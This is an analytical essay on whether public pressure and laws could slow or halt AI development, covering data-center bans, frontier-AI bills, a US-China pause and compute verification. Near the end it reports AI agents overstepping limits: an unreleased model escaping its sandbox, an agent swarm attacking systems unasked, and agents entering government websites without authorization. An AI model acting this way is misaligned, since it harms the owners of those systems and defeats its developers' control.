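Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned American capacity. If all those projects were canceled, and only American capacity mattered, AI would be delayed by about eight months. This is close to the worst case for the companies, because a state "likely to restrict" data centers may only make them pay for their own power, and some sites in these states are already well under way.

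The moratorium in Texas would probably be temporary. The legislative session that could satisfy Hinojosa's conditions ends in mid-2027, so the delay can be modeled as a quarter of national capacity always running six months behind schedule. That quarter would be at 2^(−6/9), or 63%, of its normal level. Total capacity would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.63, or about 91% of normal, which corresponds to a delay of 1.3 months under the formula. This estimate is probably too high, because it includes delays to sites already running or under construction.

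Relocation would shrink the delay further. If half of the 45% moved to friendlier states or went ahead under new rules, the lasting loss would be 22.5% and the delay 3.3 months. The Data Center Coalition complained that Monterey Park's ban signals to companies that the area is "closed for business", which implies that other places are open. But moving takes time, because a company has to find land, power and a willing town again, and the number of willing towns is falling.

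Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency also doubled every nine months, useful capacity would double every four and a half months, and every delay in the table would be half as long. But finding these improvements takes a lot of computing, so a shortage of data centers would slow them too.

Grid limits could raise or lower the estimate. A project that would have waited two years for a grid connection loses nothing from a six-month moratorium during that wait. But a power shortage also makes relocation harder, because a developer who leaves Texas needs another state with hundreds of megawatts to spare.

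The best reason to think the delay could be longer is that investors may put less money into AI. Williams reports that shares of several AI and data center companies fell after the election as investors expected more government oversight. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* (2026) quotes Wall Street analysts as saying that the results could slow construction in some parts of the country. The formula assumes a one-time loss, after which growth continues at the old rate. If investors put less money into AI every year, the growth rate would fall. With a doubling time of 12 months instead of nine, a 16-fold increase in capacity would take 48 months rather than 36, and the gap would keep widening. A fall in share prices after one election is weak evidence that investment will drop in this way, though, and share prices also respond to profits, interest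 rates and much else.

Figures for projects actually lost would be better than these assumptions, but there is little data so far. The clearest cancellation is Monterey Park's. Sunbury's size limit threatens a planned $2 billion Amazon project whose fate is still unclear, and Meta's site in Piqua has lost its political support but may still have its approval. AIAIAI.FYI's map showed eight projects in trouble in November, compared with 96 large sites operating or under construction. The size of the projects matters more than their number. Nexus Hubbard, a Texas site meant mostly to serve Anthropic, is already under construction and is planned to have 6,400 megawatts, more than four times as much as Piqua's. One decision about it could matter more than most of the November ballot measures combined.

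A reasonable guess is that the restrictions voters have passed and the new governors have promised would cause a delay of one to four months, or possibly eight if the states turn out to be much stricter than expected. By the same formula, a five-year delay would require the world to permanently lose 99% of its AI computing capacity.

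## What national legislatures have done about AI

Local bans might delay AI by a few months. A national legislature could go much further by forbidding companies to train more capable models anywhere in the country, but none has done so. That doesn't refute Premise 4, that governments act on what the majority wants, because surveys have found no settled majority for a halt. A fairer test is whether legislatures have passed the safety rules that large majorities want.

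### Congress and the states

Most Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, but Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

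Congress has restricted one use of AI. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-made fakes. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Congress can evidently ban something that hardly any member wants to defend, but this law does not affect how companies develop models.

Much of the fighting over AI in Congress has been about preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed, by 215 votes to 214, a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That margin overstates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the provision, voted to remove it after a compromise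 collapsed.

By November 2025, Republican leaders were promoting similar language again, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from them. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade a judge that any law it challenges is invalid.

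Supporters of preemption then began to ask for less. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have preempted only state laws on the development of models, for three years. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a September Senate draft would have overridden state laws but, in exchange, given the federal government power to block unsafe models. By December, Congress had three main proposals on frontier AI, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable."

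### What the states have enacted

The states kept their power to regulate frontier AI but have used it cautiously. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the safety-testing bill that most Californians supported in an AI Policy Institute poll. It would have required outside audits and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, though he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

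In 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. The law does not give the state power to stop a model's release.

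New York's RAISE Act has a similar history. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 forbade companies to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to remove this rule and bring the law closer to California's. Once the law takes effect in January 2027, companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident.

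Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier AI bill, SB 315, in the spring of 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that three states have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These are mostly disclosure rules, and how strict they turn out to be depends partly on enforcement. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's enforcement choices will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

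The legislatures of California and New York both passed a rule against releasing dangerous models, and in each state the governor got rid of it. Polls on whether "the government" should regulate AI can't capture this kind of disagreement within a government.

### The three federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act started out with Republican support. Obernolte introduced it on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The July text divides developers by size (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

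| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Report on models and safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo assessment by a licensed outside organization |

All three categories cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by evading its developer's control.

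The outside organizations would check whether developers had reduced these risks to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This falls far short of what opponents of superintelligence want, because a company could in principle release a model with a real chance of causing a catastrophe if the expected benefits were large enough.

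The text also lets the regulator raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, models that the law was meant to cover could fall below the threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to include them.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, an explanation of the July bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", although the bill also contains an emergency authority. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues report that the new version would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards.

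Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would do the testing. The approval requirement could delay a release indefinitely but would not stop training.

The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that appeared unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models harmed other people through actions the developers had not intended. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs' office, describes the bill as setting minimum protections that states could strengthen.

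The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that could limit development itself. According to Hashim and colleagues, a federal agency could require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as computing power. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. An agency that set the permitted growth rate at zero would impose a halt. Companies would surely sue, arguing that Congress had authorized limits on growth, not an end to it, and they might well win.

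Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models. If computing capacity doubles every nine months, it will quadruple before the main rules apply.

### What stands between the bills and enactment

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses. The sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.

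A bill normally has to clear a committee before the whole chamber votes on it, and the chamber's leaders decide whether to hold that vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said AI companies "can self-regulate" and rejected a moratorium because of competition with China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Senate Republican leaders were negotiating over a bill but doubted it would get a vote. Democratic leaders will control the schedule from January, so a vote is much more likely.

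Democrats will also need Republican votes in the Senate, because opponents can filibuster a bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate. The SAFE AI Act's only Republican backer, Maloy, likes that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. But many Republicans have wanted preemption (overriding state laws) in return for federal rules, and preemption loses Democratic votes. The FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor when it overrode some state laws, but some Democrats and safety advocates disliked it. The revised version addresses their objection and has no Republican sponsor.

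Trump could then veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take up to 290 representatives and 67 senators. In September, he called the alarm about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

The Trump administration has moved a little since September. It made what Semafor describes as a nonbinding accord with the frontier companies (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize how the administration already handles new models. Trump therefore seems more likely to sign a mild bill than he did in September, though he could also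 cite the accord as a reason not to legislate.

### The European Union

The EU already has a binding law on frontier AI, the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. Its strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

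These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so it lets the EU remove a dangerous model from sale but not stop a company from building one.

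The Act also bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior, and regulates "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. It argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready and that simpler rules would help European businesses compete. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments agreed to postpone most of these rules to December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, the new date is August 2028. The delay doesn't cover the duties for the most capable models.

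Roughly half of people in France, Germany and Spain want AI to slow down. The EU's AI Act partly meets that demand by requiring developers to do more before they sell a model, but it does not limit the pace of development. Public demand for a slowdown probably did not prompt the law, since the European Commission drafted it in 2021, before chatbots were popular.

### Britain

British opinion is similar, but Britain has no equivalent law. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models. Labour won, but Parliament has still not passed such a law.

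In early 2026 the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence, but the law did not change. In September the government set out its position in a written answer to a Conservative peer, published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and that its AI Security Institute should share information about frontier models with its counterparts abroad. The answer proposed no limit on development.

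A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but the government said a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Bills like this rarely become law without the government's help. Ben Lake, of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, also wants limits on superintelligence and an international agreement, as Mansfield (2026) reports in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*. In November, Davies (2026) wrote in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that the debate would be the first of its kind in the elected chamber.

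The government's tone changed at the end of that month. Burnham told a committee of MPs that the day should start a new conversation about AI, and read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were "now using AI to build their next models." The MP Liam Byrne, who had asked about the danger of losing control of such systems, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Burnham also set out new principles for AI safety, but they had not yet become a bill.

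### South Korea

South Korea has regulated AI even though it was one of the least worried countries in Pew's 2025 survey, which suggests that legislatures don't respond only to public worry. The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must assess and reduce safety risks.

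South Korea's AI law is light. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Much of the law is about promoting the industry. Japan, where the public is also fairly relaxed about AI, passed an AI law in 2025 with no penalties. Even so, South Korea has a national safety law for frontier models, while the United States, whose public is among the most worried in the world, has none. How worried a country's public is about AI is therefore a poor guide to whether the country has legislated.

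### From disclosure to a ban

The table puts the main measures in rough order, from the mildest to the strictest.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Strongest requirement |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Agreed, nonbinding | Outside safety auditors |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted | Public safety frameworks and incident reports |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force | Risk assessment, with small fines |
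| EU AI Act | In force for frontier models | Testing, with power to withdraw a model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | Outside assessment, with power to block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Power to block a model and limit growth in capabilities |
| Sobel's bill | Proposed, government opposed | Ban on superintelligence |

Every measure that has become law is a restriction. The strictest is the EU's power to withdraw a model, which applies only to models a company has put on the market.

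### Why so little has become law

Veto points, the stages at which a bill can be blocked, explain the American record fairly well. Since 2025, Congress has passed neither the preemption of state AI laws that the industry wanted nor the safety rules that the public wanted. If companies simply got their way, Congress would have passed preemption. California, New York and Illinois all passed AI laws, and they have fewer obstacles because Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers in each state. But veto points can't explain why Britain has no frontier AI law, since its government had a majority in the Commons and could have passed one, but chose other priorities.

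Low salience helps to explain that choice, since a government loses little by putting off AI when few voters rank it among their top issues. The events of September 2026 are consistent with this. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender 2026) reports that after a series of alarming warnings from the industry, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to have the government test advanced AI. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that Kennedy was preparing his bill that week and Bernie Sanders was calling for a ban on superintelligence. Senators expected none of the proposals to move. The added attention quickly produced more bills, but three months is too short to tell whether it will produce laws.

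Lobbying seems to affect what the bills contain more than whether they exist. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might even have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Technology companies also opposed SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, and both governors removed the provision that could have blocked a model. The companies' arguments, rather than their influence, may have persuaded the governors, but the public record isn't enough to tell which did. The industry's campaign spending gives politicians another reason to be careful.

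Nearly all these laws and bills reflect hopes for economic growth. Those hopes were one reason for the EU's delay and account for much of South Korea's Act, and the July FRONTIER Act weighs a model's benefits against its chance of causing a catastrophe. Voters share some of these hopes, so growth explains why legislatures choose mild rules better than it explains a gap between legislatures and the public. National security may explain more of the gap, because voters care less about competition with China, Johnson's main argument against a moratorium, than about keeping AI under human control.

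Some politicians also disagree with voters about the danger. Johnson says the industry's warnings about human extinction are overstated, while most Americans are at least somewhat concerned about it. Some experts agree with him and others don't. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for British MPs, notes continuing disagreement over what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them. A representative who thinks the public is mistaken may vote against the public's wishes in good faith.

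For ordinary safety rules, the gap between American public opinion and law is probably due mostly to the many points at which a bill can be blocked and the low priority voters give the issue. Both obstacles could weaken in 2027 if Democratic leaders schedule votes and voters keep paying attention. Superintelligence is a harder case for Premise 4. Most American voters probably oppose building it, but none of the three main bills in Congress would ban it. In Britain, about 70 lawmakers have asked for a ban, roughly one in twenty members of the two houses.

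## Whether restrictions could stop AI development

Legislatures have not passed any law that would stop AI development, but they might later pass one intended to. Premise 5 is that such a law would stop development rather than just slow it down or move it to another country. Opponents of a halt usually reply that China would continue developing AI.

### The rivalry argument

Their reasoning has three steps.

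Step 1: If one democracy stops developing frontier AI, other countries continue.

Step 2: The country that stopped loses power to them.

Step 3: No government will accept that loss.

Conclusion: No government will stop.

When reporters in Ireland asked President Trump on September 13, 2026, whether the AI industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026)). Two weeks later, just after a three-day summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He added that he would rather not work with China on AI because a country in the lead has no reason to share (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026)).

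Step 1 is uncertain. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and could steal American algorithms. To take invented numbers, suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and losing this help makes them a third slower. They would need 12 months to reach the point where the Americans had stopped, and nobody would be advancing the frontier until then. An American halt could therefore work for a while and then fail.

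Step 2 depends on how long the halt lasts. If the United States leads "by a lot", as Trump says, it can pause briefly and still be ahead. His objection is much stronger against a permanent halt. Step 3 has exceptions. For example, Sweden gave up its plans for nuclear weapons, and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons it had, after each decided it was safer without them. Whether a government would do the same with AI depends on what it thinks it would gain by winning.

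### When two rivals would both stop

Imagine two countries that each choose whether to race or stop. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The other country has the same preferences.

| Outcome | If winning alone is best | If a mutual stop is best |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| It races and the other stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It stops and the other races | 1 | 1 |

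If winning alone is best, a country does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other stops, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had stopped. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the rivalry argument is correct in this case.

The argument that countries would break an agreement to stop AI development fails if each country considers a mutual stop the best outcome. A country that expects the other to stop then gets a payoff of 4 by stopping and 3 by racing, so neither has a reason to break the agreement. A government would have these preferences if it thought nobody could control superintelligence, because winning the race would then endanger the winner too.

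Even so, each country has to be fairly sure that the other will stop. If p is the chance that the other stops, stopping is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Stopping is better when p is above one half. If being left behind were a disaster worth −5 instead of 1, p would have to be above seven eighths. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, concludes that a pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust.

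Good inspection could sustain an agreement even between countries that would each prefer to win alone. Suppose a cheater has a chance d of getting caught early, after which the other country races too. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − d) + 2d, or 4 − 2d, while keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is worth less than keeping the agreement when the chance of detection is above one half. Much of the disagreement about China is therefore about whether anyone could detect cheating in time.

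China is behind the United States in AI, though the table treats the two countries as equals. A freeze today would keep China behind, and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept permanent second place. He wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI progress to get a mutual deal. Such a threat would make racing less attractive to China, but it might also convince China's leaders that the deal was meant to hold their country back.

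Despite Trump's remarks, the two governments have begun to cooperate a little. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei (2026). A hotline would let the two sides talk after an accident, but it wouldn't limit either side's AI.

### How voters weigh China against control

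American voters rate keeping AI under human control as a higher priority than competing with China. But the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported had people rate each goal separately, so they could ask for control without giving anything up. Respondents to Politico's poll were split when pollsters mentioned the risk of falling behind other countries.

Many voters thus seem to want a slowdown but don't want their country to slow down alone. Their preferences are close to those of a country whose first choice is a mutual stop. It would be better to poll people on a slowdown that China had also accepted and that inspectors could verify. I expect more support for that than Politico found, unless people doubted that the inspections would work.

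### What enforcement would need

A government that wanted to enforce a halt would have to find large training runs, which are visible because they use so many chips and so much electricity. Several American laws and bills cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip from 2022, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a developer would need about 29,000 of them to reach 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. With cooling, these chips would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes.

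A building like that is hard to hide. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed to a tenth, 2,900 chips and 4 megawatts would be enough, and the site could look like an ordinary warehouse. Enforcement would therefore get harder each year unless the halt also slowed research into algorithms.

| Measure | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on advanced chips | Where newly made chips go | Chips already sold or smuggled, and what any chip is doing |
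| Monitoring of large data centers | Construction and power use, and forbidden training if inspectors can check the computing | Small or disguised sites |
| An agreement between states | Suspicious sites in member countries, if inspectors have a right to enter | Sites that nobody suspects, and countries that don't join |

Limiting AI chips is practical because so few companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Governments could require a record of every new chip and its owner. That record would not cover the millions of chips already in use. American prosecutors have also charged people with smuggling restricted chips to China.

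Satellites can spot a large data center, as Epoch AI's database shows, but one used to train a new model looks much the same from above as one used to answer users' questions. Telling them apart requires checking the computing itself. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) compares two ways to do this.

Inference-only verification checks that chips are only running permitted models, not training new ones. An inspector could rerun a random sample of the computations and see whether the results match. If 1% of a site's computing were forbidden training, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching some of it (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The operator could also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation ran as declared but doesn't reveal the data.

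Training verification instead checks that training stays within an agreed limit, such as a maximum number of operations. It would allow some development to continue, but Lui considers it technically harder. Inference-only verification suits a halt better, though she warns against relying on it almost entirely. Both methods also need a way to account for undeclared chips, so checking data centers works much better if governments also track chips.

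Most verification methods are still being researched. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses verification based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and finds that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing. A cruder rule would be easier to enforce. If countries agreed to shut their largest AI data centers, inspectors would only have to confirm that the buildings were drawing no power. But people would lose many AI products they now use, which few governments would accept without a very good reason.

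An international agreement could give inspectors the right to visit sites in other countries and settle what happens if they find a violation, but it wouldn't detect violations by itself. It also couldn't recall existing models, because anyone with a copy can make more.

So Premise 5 is partly true of the United States acting alone. Congress could stop training at the large American sites, whose owners and locations are mostly known, and the frontier would probably stop advancing until foreign developers caught up. A lasting worldwide halt would need an agreement that includes China. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) describes a scenario for such an agreement that begins after a "warning shot", an accident frightening enough to change what governments want.

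### Whether there is a middle ground

A LessWrong essay on the political feasibility of stopping AI gives a reason to think political will could appear quickly. It argues that there is only a narrow gap between a society too unconcerned to do much about AI and one so alarmed that getting rid of advanced AI chips seems moderate. According to the essay, people who accept that AI could kill everyone still tend to recommend policies suited to a much smaller danger, although destroying the chips would hardly be extreme if there were a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years.

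The author also expects people to prefer stopping AI to regulating it once they take the risk seriously. Most people would find very powerful AI worrying even if companies kept control of it, since it could take their jobs or help governments watch them. "Stop AI" is also easy to understand, while complicated rules depend on details and on experts people may not trust. Many people also don't want AI to make humans irrelevant.

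So far, however, governments seem to have many options between doing nothing and stopping AI. Most Americans are at least somewhat concerned about extinction, but safety rules are more reliably popular than a halt. The alarm of September 2026 produced a nonbinding accord, promises to hire auditors and several bills on testing. In the thermostatic model, measures like these reduce demand for stronger ones. The author could reply that the public doesn't yet take the danger seriously enough, but then nobody can test the claim until the public does.

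A commenter on the essay raised another objection, arguing that trust in government is so low that few people expect it to act for them, and that leaders see AI as their best chance of recovering lost prestige. On this view, leaders would rather continue with AI and have some chance of winning than give it up and face certain decline. Someone replied that distrust is a reason to prefer a ban to regulation, because a ban takes less skill to carry out.

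Another commenter compared AI to the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. The commenter argued that money and military advantage both favor continuing, and that public disapproval has worked only where the trouble it caused for those involved outweighed the value of the activity. Someone replied that AI is harder to stop, since the Manhattan Project was secret and depended on a few decision-makers. A third objection was that people can all dislike something, such as going to work on Monday morning, and still be unable to escape it.

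### Giving politicians permission

The most hopeful comment came from someone who had just met with congressional offices. In this view, politicians already have fears about AI, and public awareness helps mainly by making them feel free to act on those fears.

Suppose 100 legislators privately want a halt, but each will say so only after ten colleagues have. Nobody speaks, so there is no public sign of support. If letters from voters then persuade ten of them to speak first, the other 90 can follow. Public opinion could therefore have a large effect without changing any votes at an election. But this process only brings out what legislators already want. About 70 British lawmakers have publicly supported a ban on superintelligence, while in Congress the fears of September mostly brought out support for testing.

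*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, another essay, extends the idea beyond politicians. A whistleblower is more likely to come forward if the public will be sympathetic. Companies that want to look responsible make promises that activists, investors and regulators can later hold them to. Such promises can also be an easy way to calm people down, as when the oil company BP called itself "Beyond Petroleum" without giving up oil. The essay acknowledges this but argues that even insincere promises are more useful than none.

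### Stigma, staff and investors

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that public hostility could slow AI more than even very strict regulation. He expected unemployment, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to provoke a moral backlash. If people came to see AI research as evil, researchers would lose friends and status, and many could move to respectable jobs in fields such as video games or cybersecurity. Investors and suppliers, from chip makers to law firms, would avoid AI companies for fear of sharing the stigma. Bans would also become easier to pass, as they did for human cloning.

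Miller's mechanism needs no vote in Congress, but it would have to work in many countries, and people in China are often more positive about AI than Americans are. It also requires people to condemn the makers of products they use. About half of American adults use chatbots, so neighbors are unlikely to shun a researcher for building one.

Investors show little sign of shunning AI companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a public share sale set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed his company's public share sale until it could make "confident safety decisions", but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

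Staff have had more effect, though they have been driven more by their own fears than by stigma. Lifland and colleagues report that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in the summer of 2026 asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

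If researchers resigned to try to stop AI, those who left would probably be the most worried, so the remaining staff might be less cautious as a group. Companies also depend less on researchers as AI does more of the research. A mass departure would still hurt them, but most signers of the letter were asking for a slower pace, and they could want that without being ready to resign.

### The calls for a slowdown

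By September, some company leaders were saying similar things. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace". On September 12, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

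Amodei's plan has three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He had previously written that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies slowed down, and that he could not see how to persuade them to stop.

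*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) describes how other leaders responded. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said each company should make its own technology safe. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, saw no need for new laws. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control it.

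None of them was asking for a halt. Altman said that pacing doesn't mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Amodei made the same distinction in his September essay, and in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Voters who heard that the industry wanted to slow down could easily have thought the two sides were closer than they were.

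According to Superville and Tang, White House adviser David Sacks replied that the companies set the pace and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. That is a fair point about each company's own decisions, but a joint limit is harder because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, and Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination would need the government's support. The administration was telling companies to slow themselves down while promising not to slow them down itself.

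### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. Axios reported that the pause lasted two weeks and covered some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability.

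The September pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorization. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company stopped training its most advanced models until it was confident it had additional safeguards. The company also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but did not meet the company's standard on unauthorized behavior. OpenAI said in November that the pause ran from September 20 to October 1.

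The two pauses add up to about 25 days at one company, less than the one to four months by which local restrictions on data centers might delay the industry. The first pause covered only part of OpenAI's training, and the company kept selling its existing models throughout both pauses and announced new products on September 29. The pauses do show that a frontier developer can stop training at short notice and survive, which makes it harder to argue that even a brief stop is impossible.

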